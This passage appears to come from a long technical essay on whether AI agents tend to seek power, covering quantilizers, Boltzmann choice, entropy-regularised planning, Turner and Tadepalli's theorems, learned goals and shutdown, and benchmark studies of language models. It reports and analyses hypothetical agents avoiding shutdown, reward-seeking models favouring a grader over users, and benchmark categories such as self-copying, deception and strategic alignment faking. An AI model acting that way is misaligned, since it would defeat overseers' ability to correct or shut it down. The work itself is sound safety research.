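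The first half of the argument uses a long, fixed list of strategies drawn at random from the base. On average, one in every 1/*q* strategies is in the top fraction *q*, so one of these probably appears early in the list. A maximiser can identify that strategy by its position in the list, which takes about log₂(1/*q*) bits. The maximiser can therefore do at least as well as some strategy that the quantilizer might pick.

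The second half starts from the best strategy that *n* bits can describe. If the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, it gives this one a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer whose *q* is somewhat smaller than 2⁻ⁿ will pick a strategy at least as good.

Both halves compare how well the agents achieve their stated goal, but not how much hidden harm they do. The equivalence also holds only up to a constant number of extra bits. Twenty extra bits would correspond to dividing *q* by about a million. With the human-like base described earlier, a quantilizer whose risk was at most one in ten thousand would no longer guarantee any protection after that change.

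The risk depends even more on what the bits can refer to. Suppose a maximiser has 7 bits, enough to pick from a list of 128 plans. If the designers drew the list from a base distribution in which one plan in a million seeks power, the chance that the maximiser picks such a plan is at most 128 in a million. If the bits can instead describe any short computer program, one of those programs might amount to an instruction to build a maximiser.

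The second half of the critic's argument works only if the base makes a strategy likely when a short program can describe it. A base built from human behaviour may give the same strategy a far lower probability, and a quantilizer would then need a far smaller *q* to choose it.

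## Boltzmann choice: better options are more likely, not certain

A quantilizer ignores the size of the gaps between options, but under Boltzmann choice the gaps determine everything. If option *a* has expected utility *u*(*a*), an agent with temperature *T* picks it with

probability of *a* = exp(*u*(*a*)/*T*) ÷ (the sum of exp(*u*(*b*)/*T*) over all options *b*)

Here exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, with *e* about 2.72. The odds of one option against another depend only on the difference between their utilities. At *T* = 1, each extra unit of utility multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Even a terrible option has some chance of being chosen, like the coffee robot's 0.02% chance of staying put.

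### Where the formula comes from

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about choices that vary from one occasion to the next. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) explains that the axiom holds exactly when the odds of choosing *a* over *b* stay the same whatever other options are available. Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If every option also has some chance of being chosen over every other, then each has a positive weight, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to that weight.

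Luce's axiom doesn't determine how the weights depend on utility. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives this dependence using an argument that goes back to Luce. Suppose better options are more likely, and the odds between two options depend only on their difference in utility. If *a* is 2 units better than *b*, and *b* is 3 units better than *c*, then *a* is 5 units better than *c*. The odds for a difference of 5 must therefore equal the odds for a difference of 2 multiplied by the odds for a difference of 3. Only an exponential function satisfies this rule for every pair of differences, and its only free parameter is the temperature.

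The economist Daniel McFadden reached the same formula from a theory of maximisers. In the early 1970s, as he recalled in Access Magazine, he drew on the work of Luce and others to build a practical model of choices between separate alternatives, such as ways of travelling. In this model, each option's utility has a random part, and the person chooses the option with the highest utility. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, reports that if the random parts are independent and identically distributed, Luce's formula follows for exactly one shape of distribution. The choice frequencies are the same whether the random parts describe one person whose tastes fluctuate or a population with different fixed tastes. A machine that misjudges its options at random and always takes the one it rates highest could therefore look exactly like a Boltzmann chooser.

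The name comes from physics. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) notes that the formula has the same form as Boltzmann's probability of finding a physical system in a state with a given energy, with low energy in place of high utility.

Turner and Tadepalli take their definition from a model of planning in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), which tried to explain how people guess what someone else is trying to do. The researchers showed 16 people short films of "aliens" moving around obstacles towards one of three marked goals, and asked which goal seemed most likely. Their models assumed that an alien chose its steps with Boltzmann probabilities, so it usually moved efficiently but sometimes strayed. A model in which the alien could change its goal matched people's ratings closely, with a correlation of up to 0.98. A model with one fixed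 goal reached only 0.83, because it had to treat every detour as a random lapse. These results are evidence about how people interpret behaviour, and give little reason to expect a capable machine to choose this way.

### What the temperature does

As *T* approaches 0, a Boltzmann chooser becomes a maximiser that breaks ties at random. As *T* grows without limit, differences in utility stop mattering and it picks uniformly among all its options. The table shows Pac-Man's chance of survival between these limits when the three outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0. Each row covers two of the six goals.

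| Ghost's utility | *T* near 0 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 10 | Very large *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

Every column averages 2/3, as it must for any rule that always picks something and depends only on utilities. Raising the temperature leaves this average unchanged but makes survival more likely under some goals and less likely under others. Going from *T* = 1 to *T* = 10 raises the chance of death from almost nothing to 19% if death is worth 0, but cuts it from 99% to 51% if death is worth 10. A high temperature makes shutdown more likely in an agent that would rather avoid it, but less reliable in an agent whose designers made it prefer shutdown.

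At *T* = 10, the agent is more likely to survive than die under four of the goals, and slightly more likely to die under the other two. Above about 10.4, it chooses the ghost less than half the time even when the ghost is its favourite outcome, so it is more likely to survive under all six goals.

A temperature means nothing without a scale for the utilities. As Pitis notes, multiplying every utility and the temperature by the same number leaves the choices unchanged. An agent with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and a temperature of 10 behaves like one with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 and a temperature of 1. (One line in Turner and Tadepalli's appendix multiplies by *T* where their definition divides by it. This appears to be a slip, and their theorem holds either way.)

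Randomness also lowers the agent's average utility. In the Pac-Man scene, the average is 9.97 at *T* = 1, 6.6 at *T* = 10 and 5 for a completely random choice. Designers who want a useful machine will therefore prefer a low temperature, at which it behaves much like a maximiser when the gaps in utility between options are large.

### Crowding out the best option

A large number of mediocre options can outweigh a much better one. Suppose one option is better by *D* than each of *n* equally good rivals. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the best option's weight gives

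probability of the best option = 1/(1 + *n* exp(−*D*/*T*))

This falls below one half once *n* exceeds exp(*D*/*T*).

For example, suppose designers want a machine to shut down after its task, so they make shutdown worth 10 and every way of carrying on worth 5. At *T* = 1, the probability of shutdown falls below 50% when there are more than 148 ways of carrying on. It is 13% with 1,000 ways and about 0.15% with 100,000. A maximiser or a satisficer with a threshold of 8 would shut down every time, however many ways of carrying on there were. A quantilizer with a uniform base and *q* = 0.01 would shut down only about 10% of the time with 1,000 ways of carrying on.

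For shutdown to remain more likely than not, its advantage must exceed *T* ln *n*, where ln is the natural logarithm. This threshold grows slowly with the number of rivals. At *T* = 1, it is 6.9 for a thousand rivals and 13.8 for a million. But the number of plans can grow exponentially with their length. A machine with ten actions at each of a hundred steps has 10¹⁰⁰ plans. In a Boltzmann choice among complete plans at *T* = 1, a single plan would need an advantage of more than 230 to have an even chance against the rest.

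Crowding raises the probability of whichever outcome has more options on the list, whether that is survival or shutdown. If the list contained a thousand ways of shutting down and only one of carrying on, crowding would make shutdown more likely.

### When having options is worth something

So far, the agent has chosen directly among outcomes. An agent that plans step by step also needs to value intermediate states, and there is more than one way to extend Boltzmann choice to them.

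One answer comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a family of methods that reward an agent for varied choices as well as for achieving its goal. Entropy measures this variety. If the agent picks option *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the entropy of its choice is −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, which is 0 when one option is certain and ln *n* when all *n* options are equally likely. The agent maximises its expected reward plus *T* times the entropy of its choice in each state it visits. Developers use these methods partly because varied behaviour helps an agent explore.

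For a single decision, the best probabilities under this objective are exactly the Boltzmann ones. The highest total the agent can achieve is the soft value of the state:

soft value = *T* ln(the sum of exp(*u*(*b*)/*T*) over all options *b*)

The soft value is a smooth version of the maximum, and approaches the ordinary maximum as *T* goes to 0 (*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). If *n* options are all worth *u*, the soft value is *u* + *T* ln *n*, so it rises with the number of options even though none is worth more than *u*.

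Suppose one door leads to a single outcome worth 9.9 and another leads to twenty outcomes worth 7 each. At *T* = 1, the soft value behind the second door is 7 + ln 20, or about 10.0, so a soft planner chooses that door with probability 52%. A Boltzmann choice among all 21 outcomes gives the twenty outcomes the same combined probability. When actions have deterministic results and the agent doesn't discount the future, soft planning always reproduces the direct choice among outcomes, including the crowding.

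An agent can instead make a Boltzmann choice at each step but value a state by its best continuation. It then compares 7 with 9.9, so it picks the door with twenty outcomes only 5% of the time. Adding more outcomes worth 7 would not change that probability.

Baker and colleagues used a third method, in which the agent values a state by the average result of its own noisy behaviour from there on, with no bonus for variety. Mediocre options can then lower a state's value, because the agent may choose them by mistake. The table compares Pac-Man's chance of survival under the three methods at *T* = 10, if he first chooses left or right and then a fruit.

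| Value of going right | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fruit | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Average under noisy choice | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Soft value | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Only soft planning keeps the average of 2/3. The other agents' choices depend on how the maze groups the outcomes as well as on their utilities, so these agents do not follow utility-only rules over outcomes. Four of the six goals still favour survival under each method, but the average advantage is much smaller.

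The bonus for options also accumulates over time. Consider a robot with no goal, so that every reward is 0. At each step it can take any of four ordinary actions or switch itself off permanently. With *T* = 1 and a discount rate of 0.99, staying on has a soft value of about ln 4/(1 − 0.99), or 139, while being off has a value of 0. The probability that the robot switches itself off at any given step is less than one in 10⁶⁰. Unlike the agents that Omohundro and Bostrom described, it avoids shutdown without having a goal to achieve, because its designers made variety part of what it maximises.

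In some environments the bonus has no limit. Pitis describes an agent with two actions that it can repeat for ever. The safe action gives a reward of 10 and halves the value of the future. The risky action gives a reward of −25 and doubles the value of the future. A maximiser always takes the safe action, for a total value of 20. A soft planner with a temperature above about 2.6 has no finite value, because the bonus raises its estimate of the future until doubling that future outweighs the loss of 25. Pitis excludes such cases by assuming that the distant future eventually stops mattering under every policy.

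Pitis defends the bonus as the value of being able to choose. If an agent and an outside lottery would produce the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the agent should like choosing for itself at least as much as the lottery, because it could still change its mind. This argument is good when the agent might learn something before it acts, but the formula gives the same bonus when there is nothing left to learn. Pitis therefore treats the bonus as a design decision about whether the agent should value its own ability to choose, and a designer worried about power-seeking has an obvious reason to leave it out.

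### Red buses and blue buses

Both crowding and the soft value depend on the number of options, so they also depend on what counts as a separate option. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this problem in his 1960 review of Luce's book. Blavatskyy (2024) reports in *Debreu's choice model* that Debreu's example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony, with a second recording of the symphony under a different conductor as a third option. Later writers used buses instead of music.

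Suppose a traveller drives half the time and takes a bus half the time. Two buses, one red and one blue, run at the same time with plenty of empty seats, so she takes each a quarter of the time. If the blue bus stops running, she will presumably take the red one instead. But Luce's axiom keeps the odds of her choosing the car over the red bus at two to one, so the model predicts that she will now drive two-thirds of the time, as *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) shows.

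The same problem affects every rule that depends only on how good the options are. McFadden illustrates this with a pony and two bicycles of different colours. People split evenly between the pony and either bicycle, and they regard the bicycles as equivalent. Offered all three, half should still choose the pony and a quarter each bicycle. Such a rule can't produce this pattern, because it must give three equally good options a probability of one third each.

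Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested the prediction on routes around an obstacle. When they offered one good route on the left and one on the right, 47.5% of participants went left. They then offered a different group two extra routes on the right, similar to the first. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, but 41% went left. Their alternative model, which reduces an option's weight when many others resemble it, predicted no fall. The result was compatible with that model, but only 37 people saw the extra routes, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of adding similar options.

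An artificial agent's list of options may be an accident of its design. In the shutdown example, a program that listed ten ways of carrying on would shut down 94% of the time. If it described the same ten activities in finer detail, as 1,000 options, it would shut down 13% of the time. Designers could also manipulate the list to make shutdown more likely, by adding a separate entry for shutting down at every second of the next hour. The goalless robot's tendency to stay on is also an artefact of its list if its four actions are four ways of doing nothing.

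Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Boltzmann choice gives the paraphrases together 91% of the probability. One remedy is a nested model, which McFadden introduced in 1978. The agent first chooses between groups of similar options and then within a group, with a separate temperature for each stage. It values each group by the soft value of the group's options at the temperature used within groups.

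If the car and the two buses are equally good, the odds of taking some bus rather than the car are then

2 to the power (inner temperature ÷ outer temperature)

When the temperatures are equal, the odds are the original two to one. As the inner temperature approaches 0, a group's value approaches that of its best member, and the odds approach even. The agent that values a state by its best continuation does the same thing, with each door of the maze as a group. Utilities alone don't determine which options belong together, so someone still has to decide.

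### Weighting options by a base distribution

A base distribution offers another way to handle duplicates. Let *P*(*a*) be the base probability of option *a*. The base-weighted form of Boltzmann choice picks each option with probability proportional to

*P*(*a*) exp(*u*(*a*)/*T*)

With a uniform base, this is the ordinary formula. If the base instead assigns 1/2 to the car and divides the other 1/2 among the buses, the traveller still drives half the time after a third bus is added, because the new bus reduces only the other buses' probabilities.

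With the human assistants' habits as its base and *T* = 1, the coffee robot goes to the café 36% of the time, the canteen 40% and the vending machine 24%. The café figure is between the assistants' 10% and the 67% given by the ordinary formula.

This form is also the solution to a common training problem. Developers often want a system to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference policy, such as its own behaviour before the latest training. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the system picks option *a* with probability *p*(*a*), the divergence is the sum of *p*(*a*) ln(*p*(*a*)/*P*(*a*)), which is 0 when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The system then maximises

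expected utility − *T* × (divergence of *p* from *P*)

To find the best *p*, let *Z* be the sum of *P*(*a*) exp(*u*(*a*)/*T*) over all options, and let *p*\* be the base-weighted Boltzmann distribution, *P*(*a*) exp(*u*(*a*)/*T*)/*Z*. Taking logarithms gives *u*(*a*) = *T* ln *Z* + *T* ln(*p*\*(*a*)/*P*(*a*)). If we substitute this into the objective, the terms with *P*(*a*) cancel and leave

*T* ln *Z* − *T* × (divergence of *p* from *p*\*)

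Only the second term depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* equals *p*\*. Pitis notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models on human judgements, uses this objective.

The penalty also changes what options are worth. *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration* (2019) gives the soft value, which in the present notation is *T* ln *Z*. For twenty options worth 7, each with a base probability of 1/20, this is exactly 7, so having twenty of them adds no value. If the base is split evenly between the two doors, the agent now picks the outcome worth 9.9 about 95% of the time. The goalless robot's behaviour changes even more. With a uniform base over its five actions, it follows the base and switches itself off with probability 1/5 at each step.

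As with quantilizing, the theorem about most goals does not apply when the base is uneven. With the earlier base of 0.8 for the ghost and 0.1 for each fruit, and *T* = 10, Pac-Man is more likely to die than to survive under all six goals. The ghost gets 65% of the probability even when it is worth 0. At *T* = 1, the utilities outweigh the base, and Pac-Man is again more likely to survive under four of the six goals.

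Unless utilities are bounded, base-weighted Boltzmann choice has no equivalent of the quantilizer's 1/*q* limit, which stays the same however large a plan's advantage is. If a plan to seize resources has a base probability of one in a million and the other plans all have the same utility, the agent has an even chance of choosing it when its utility advantage is about 13.8*T*.

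## Random outcomes, random actions and trained agents

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that even an agent that picks its final outcome uniformly at random tends to keep its options open. This may seem too strong a result, because a robot that took random actions would move aimlessly, and nobody expects it to seize power.

Turner agrees that random actions are mostly harmless, but the theorem concerns random outcomes. If Pac-Man presses random buttons, a ghost will probably catch him early in the game. If he picks a random final state and steers towards it, he will usually have to survive the first level, because most final states come after it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination, which takes as much skill as ordinary driving.

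### What "uniformly at random" covers

Suppose Pac-Man has to get through a corridor in ten steps. At each step he can press any of five buttons, and four of them kill him. If he reaches the end, he can enter any one of 100 rooms, which ends the game.

| What he picks uniformly at random | Number of choices | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| A button at each step | 5 per step | About 1 in 10 million |
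| A complete plan of ten buttons and a room | About 977 million | About 1 in 10 million |
| A history, which stops if he dies | 140 | 71% |
| A final outcome, with all deaths counted as one | 101 | 99% |

The first two rows agree because a random plan is a series of random button presses chosen in advance. In the third row, 100 histories end in a room and 40 are fatal, since he can go wrong in four ways at each of ten steps.

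The theorem applies to the list of 101 outcomes, because swapping death with any room leaves the list unchanged. It doesn't apply to the list of plans, because nearly all of them lead to death, and the same swap would produce a list in which nearly all of them led to one particular room. Whether it applies to the 140 histories depends on the goal. If the agent's utility function can give every history its own value, the theorem applies, but with a strength of only 2, because the 100 surviving histories contain two whole copies of the 40 fatal ones.

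The number of plans that lead to each outcome doesn't affect a maximiser, which looks only for the best outcome, but it strongly affects the milder rules. Suppose 50 of the 101 outcomes reach a satisficer's threshold. If the satisficer picks among acceptable outcomes, it survives 99% of the time on average over the orbit. If it picks among acceptable plans, it almost always dies whenever death is acceptable, so it survives under only about half of the goals. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 and a uniform base over plans almost always dies, whatever its goal. It is also useless, because it rarely gets through the corridor even when its favourite outcome is at the other end.

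The claim that satisficers and uniform quantilizers tend to seek power therefore applies only to agents that choose among outcomes and can reliably bring them about, not to agents that apply the same rule to a list of motor commands.

### Planners that know only some of their options

No practical planner can list every outcome it could reach. Turner's argument still works for the options that the planner knows how to bring about. If Pac-Man knows a safe route to only 30 of the 100 rooms, and also knows how to die, a utility-only rule favours survival with strength 30 instead of 100.

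This assumes that the list of known options stays the same when the goal changes. Many planners use their goal to decide where to search, so their list changes with the goal. The argument can still hold for these planners if swapping the values of two outcomes also swaps the planner's chances of finding them. It can fail if some outcomes are harder to find than others regardless of their value.

Plans for acquiring a lot of power may well be harder to find than ordinary ones, because they have more steps and depend on more of the world. A weak planner might therefore be fairly safe with a decision rule that would make a better planner dangerous. Its designers could not count on that safety for long if they kept improving its search.

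### The first move in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli test their ideas on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of deadly traps and collects treasure. Rewards in the game are so rare that learning programs failed at it for years.

They begin with the agent's first action. It can go up, down, left or right, or it can jump. If each action has its own reward and the agent takes the best one, it favours the other four actions over going down with strength 4. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same for a simple learner that has 100 trials. It usually repeats the action that has paid best so far, but with probability *ε* it explores. The chance that it finds the best action is at least

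1 − (1 − *ε*/4)¹⁰⁰

This chance is about 92% when *ε* is 0.1 but only 22% when *ε* is 0.01. The proof treats the chance as close to 1, so the proof applies only to a learner that explores a fair amount.

Such a tendency can kill the agent. Suppose the agent will die unless it starts by going down the ladder. If the reward depends on which of the five actions it takes first, most reward functions favour one of the other four, and the agent dies. If the reward depends on where the agent ends up, most reward functions favour going down the ladder, because the agent has to be alive to reach nearly anything worth reaching. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent less worrying if developers can redirect it only among actions, but also less useful, since people mostly want machines for the results they produce.

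### Leaving the first room

They next attach the reward to whatever the screen shows after 1,000 steps. Some screens are visible only to an agent that has left the first room, because they show other rooms, or scores and inventories that it could not have got otherwise. For an agent that always reaches the screen with the highest reward, leaving has the advantage with a strength equal to

(number of screens that require leaving) ÷ (number of other reachable screens)

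rounded down. Turner and Tadepalli don't calculate this ratio, but it must be very large. (An agent could also leave, come back and finish on a screen that it could have reached by staying. This only adds to the cases in which it leaves.)

The proof covers a perfect planner. Finding the best screen by brute force would mean checking about 10⁶⁹⁹ sequences of actions. The reward functions give every screen its own number, and most of them would look like random noise to a person.

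A more natural reward function assigns values to a key, a sword, a torch and an amulet, and rewards the agent for the items it holds at the end. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with one key or nothing. An agent that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's value with any other item's value gives three ways to redirect the agent, and Turner and Tadepalli prove that a perfect planner favours leaving, with strength 3.

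This probably understates the incentive to explore the other rooms. According to Turner and Tadepalli's own list, an agent that explores three more rooms can finish with both a sword and a key. If both items have positive value, having both is better than having only the key, so a perfect planner would always leave.

Real learning programs are not perfect planners. For example, the DQN algorithm, a landmark in learning to play Atari games, scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge in published experiments, which means that it never picked up the first key. The agent needs that key to leave the first room, and all the other items are outside. DQN never receives a reward for any item, so changing the items' values can't affect what it learns or redirect it out of the room.

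Go-Explore, which solved the game in 2021, remembers places it has reached and returns to them to explore further. Turner and Tadepalli think it could probably be redirected from one set of items to another, but they don't prove this. They also speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to redirect, since an algorithm is useful partly because people can give it many different tasks. If so, better training methods would produce stronger tendencies to seek power. In 2022 they thought the only reason training an agent was not yet dangerous in this way was that agents could not learn the complicated behaviour needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

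Their argument links power-seeking more to competence than to maximising. An algorithm that never finds the way out of the room will not show this tendency, whatever choice rule it uses.

### When swapping rewards redirects training

A learning algorithm takes a reward function and produces a policy, often with some randomness. Turner and Tadepalli treat this whole process as the decision procedure, so the counting argument can apply to it even if nobody knows how the trained agent makes its choices.

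Take the simplified Pac-Man scene with one ghost and two fruits. Let *P*(*X* | *R*) be the probability that training with reward function *R* produces an agent that ends up with *X*, and let *R*′ be the same reward function with the rewards for the ghost and the cherry swapped. The condition is that, for every *R*,

*P*(ghost | *R*) ≤ *P*(cherry | *R*′)

In other words, training must be at least as good at steering the agent to the cherry as it was at steering it to the ghost when the ghost had the cherry's reward. Now suppose that training with *R* makes the ghost more likely than the two fruits together. Then

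*P*(fruit | *R*′) ≥ *P*(cherry | *R*′) ≥ *P*(ghost | *R*) > *P*(fruit | *R*) ≥ *P*(cherry | *R*) ≥ *P*(ghost | *R*′)

The last step applies the condition to *R*′, since swapping again gives back *R*. Training with *R*′ therefore makes a fruit more likely than the ghost, so at least as many reward functions favour survival as favour death. The ratio of two to one follows if the same condition holds for the apple and each swap leaves the remaining fruit's probability unchanged.

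This condition can hold even if training doesn't find the best policy, and even if it is better at teaching agents to reach fruit than to reach ghosts. It fails if the fruit is much harder to find. For example, if two of a trillion buttons lead to the cherry and the rest are split evenly between the ghost and the apple, a learner that tries 100 buttons will almost certainly never find the cherry, however large its reward. With unlimited time, the learner would find all three outcomes, and the condition could hold again.

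Developers can test this in a simulator by training the same algorithm with many swapped reward functions and counting how often the agent's behaviour follows the swap. This would be more informative than the theorem alone, because it would measure the assumption the theorem depends on.

### Learned goals in new situations

Training a policy in one environment does not settle how it will behave in others. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) studied an agent that can choose to shut down in a situation it never encountered in training.

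They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they model as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent earned a reward during training for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end are both goals compatible with that training. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

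In Krakovna and Kramar's scenario, one action leads to a shutdown state and the others lead to different states, all of them new to the agent. The agent's training put no limits on the rewards of these states, so swapping the rewards of any two turns one goal compatible with its training into another.

The shutdown state gives its reward once, but the agent can collect the rewards of some of the other states repeatedly. Suppose the discount rate is 0.5 and the agent can enter one of these states at the next step and stay there. Its discounted number of visits is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2. If shutdown is worth 5 and the other state is worth 1, the agent compares 5 with 2 and shuts down. With the two rewards swapped, it compares 1 with 10 and stays on.

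The swap works for any state whose discounted number of visits is greater than 1. For a state that the agent reaches ten steps later than it could shut down, and where it can then stay, this requires a discount rate above about 0.84. With *n* such states, avoiding shutdown has the advantage with strength *n*. A patient agent with 99 of them is therefore at least as likely to stay on as to shut down under 99% of the compatible goals in each orbit.

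The result depends heavily on several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must have a goal, training must be equally likely to produce any goal in the compatible set, and the agent must follow an optimal policy for the goal it learns. Because of the last assumption, the result extends the case against maximisers to learned goals but does not directly apply to satisficers or quantilizers.

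Another assumption is that no reward is negative, which favours survival from the start because staying on can add rewards but never penalties. Suppose instead that every state carries a random penalty between 0 and 1, the discount rate is 0.99, and the agent can settle at once in any of three states. Staying on then incurs about 100 times the smallest of their three penalties, while shutdown incurs a single penalty once. The agent would shut down about 98% of the time.

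The scenario also rules out the agent returning to states it saw in training. A real robot might meet an unfamiliar off switch and then go back to its usual work if nobody pressed it. Training would already have limited the rewards for that work, so many of the swaps in the proof would produce goals incompatible with the robot's training.

### Does training pick goals at random?

Turner has since rejected using counts of goals to predict what training will produce. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) describes the two main papers on power-seeking as "irrelevant counting arguments" and uses an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Of all the functions that give the right answers to a training set of four-digit additions, nearly all get most other additions wrong. A neural network trained on such a set still learns to add, because its structure and training method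 favour some functions over others, which a simple count leaves out.

The example directly challenges Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks a compatible goal at random. It doesn't show that training favours goals for which shutdown is acceptable, and Turner doesn't claim it does. A better argument would estimate how many settings of a network lead to each kind of behaviour, which is much harder than counting functions.

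Turner also denies that reinforcement learning naturally produces agents that try to get reward. In modern methods, the reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. Turner wrote in 2024 that nobody had trained a system that intentionally tried to maximise its reward.

Newer evidence makes this less clear. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports experiments on partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a capabilities-focused run with no safety training. The researchers trained each version further on synthetic documents to change its beliefs about what the grader, the system that assigns rewards, favoured. They then tested the models where this conflicted with what users or developers wanted. The models often chose what the grader favoured, and this tendency rose over the course of the original run. Training another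 model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit rewards raised its average shift towards what the grader favoured from 33% to 86%.

These results suggest that reward training can make a model care about what earns reward. They don't show that it maximises reward, or that it would gather power to get more. *The Veto Variable* points out that it remains an open question whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as a bad outcome.

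### Experiments on language models

In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark designed to find out whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks cover six kinds of behaviour:

- avoiding shutdown
- hacking computer systems
- making copies of itself
- hiding unwanted behaviour
- appearing aligned for strategic reasons
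- deceiving people

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. They chose it because its developers had released many intermediate versions. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally from automatic checks of tasks such as mathematics and coding. They used a second language model, GPT-4o, to check each response for instrumental behaviour.

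| Stage of training | Share of responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from comparisons | 38.2% |
| Reward training, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reward training, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate for a larger model from the same family fell from 35.5% after learning from examples to 22.4% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues tested only those two stages, so it isn't known whether this rate also rose before it fell.

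On this evidence, more training on rewards doesn't steadily increase instrumental behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers in mathematics or coding gives a model little direct reason to gather resources or protect itself. That fits the distinction between rewards for actions and rewards for distant outcomes, since getting a single answer right rarely depends on the model staying switched on.

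The exact figures are uncertain. With 76 tasks, the 95% range for the final model is about 5% to 20%. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of responses for the final model but only 55% at the peak. The paper's abstract and body also give different p-values for the overall fall (0.015 and 0.009 on one test), though both are below the usual 0.05 threshold.

The limit on response length might also have affected the trend. Models of this kind reason at length before they answer, and the experimenters cut off every response at a maximum length of 1,024. If later versions reasoned for longer, more of their responses may have been cut off before stating a plan that the judge could call instrumental.

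Instructions can affect scores on this benchmark far more than training did. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen3-30B Instruct with a short passage added to the end of each prompt. The rate of instrumental behaviour was 81.69% when the passage encouraged it and 2.82% when the passage discouraged it. A score on InstrumentalEval therefore reflects how a model responds to a particular request at least as much as any settled goal.

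Neither experiment tests a choice rule. The models write text about imagined situations, and nobody knows what utilities they assign to the outcomes, if they assign any. To test Turner and Tadepalli's claim, experimenters would need to give agents the same set of outcomes, swap the rewards among those outcomes, and compare maximisers with satisficers or quantilizers.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in gridworlds, simple environments made of squares. The agents had to collect coins before an episode ended, and could make the episode longer by moving onto a button. The training encouraged them to collect coins efficiently whatever the episode's length, and to be equally likely to bring about each possible length.

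Cullen and colleagues measured the second property by the entropy of the episode's length, in bits. With two possible lengths, an agent that always presses the button scores 0, and one that presses it half the time scores 1. The trained agents scored close to the best possible on both measures. In this small setting at least, training produced agents that did their task well without consistently trying to run for longer. They had learned a kind of indifference to how long they ran that neither a satisficer's threshold nor a Boltzmann-rational agent's temperature provides.

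## What a result about most goals says about one agent

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem compares all the goals an agent might have, but people who build a machine want to know what it will do with the goal it ends up with. To get from the theorem to a prediction about a single agent, an argument needs at least five premises:

1. Most rearrangements of any goal favour the larger set of outcomes over the smaller one.
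2. The outcomes on the list differ in ways that matter to the agent.
3. Choosing from the larger set gives the agent power over people.
4. The agent wants that power enough to accept the costs and risks of getting it.
5. The agent's actual goal is about as likely to be one rearrangement as another.

If all five premises are true, the agent will probably seek power over people. The theorem proves the first premise for every utility-only rule, as long as the larger set contains copies of the smaller one. The other four need separate support, and the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has given enough. His 2024 paper raised five challenges to power-seeking theorems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) keeps two of them and adds a new one about rearranged goals. It drops the other three, including the complaint that the theorems use very simple models of learning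 to describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity.

### Counting harmless outcomes

Many models represent shutdown as a single state, which is why avoiding it is better for so many goals. Thorstad imagines replacing that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, and the agent can move freely between them. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The same reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown then implies that going to Dreamland is better for most goals.

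Thorstad directs this argument at maximisers, but it applies equally to the milder rules. Suppose the ghost puts Pac-Man to sleep for ever instead of killing him, and he can choose any of four dreams. The four dreams contain two copies of the pair of fruits, so every utility-only rule favours sleep with strength 2. The average chance of sleep is 4/6 for maximisers, Boltzmann choosers and uniform quantilizers, and for satisficers that always find something acceptable.

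Defenders of the theorems could accept that agents would go to Dreamland. Thorstad replies that designers would then have an easy fix, so the theorems have not identified a lasting threat. The fix may not be so easy, because an agent that goes to Dreamland before doing any work is useless. A real machine would also need electricity and hardware to keep dreaming, and it might defend them as strongly as it would defend anything else. Thorstad's model leaves this out because nothing in it can interrupt the dreams.

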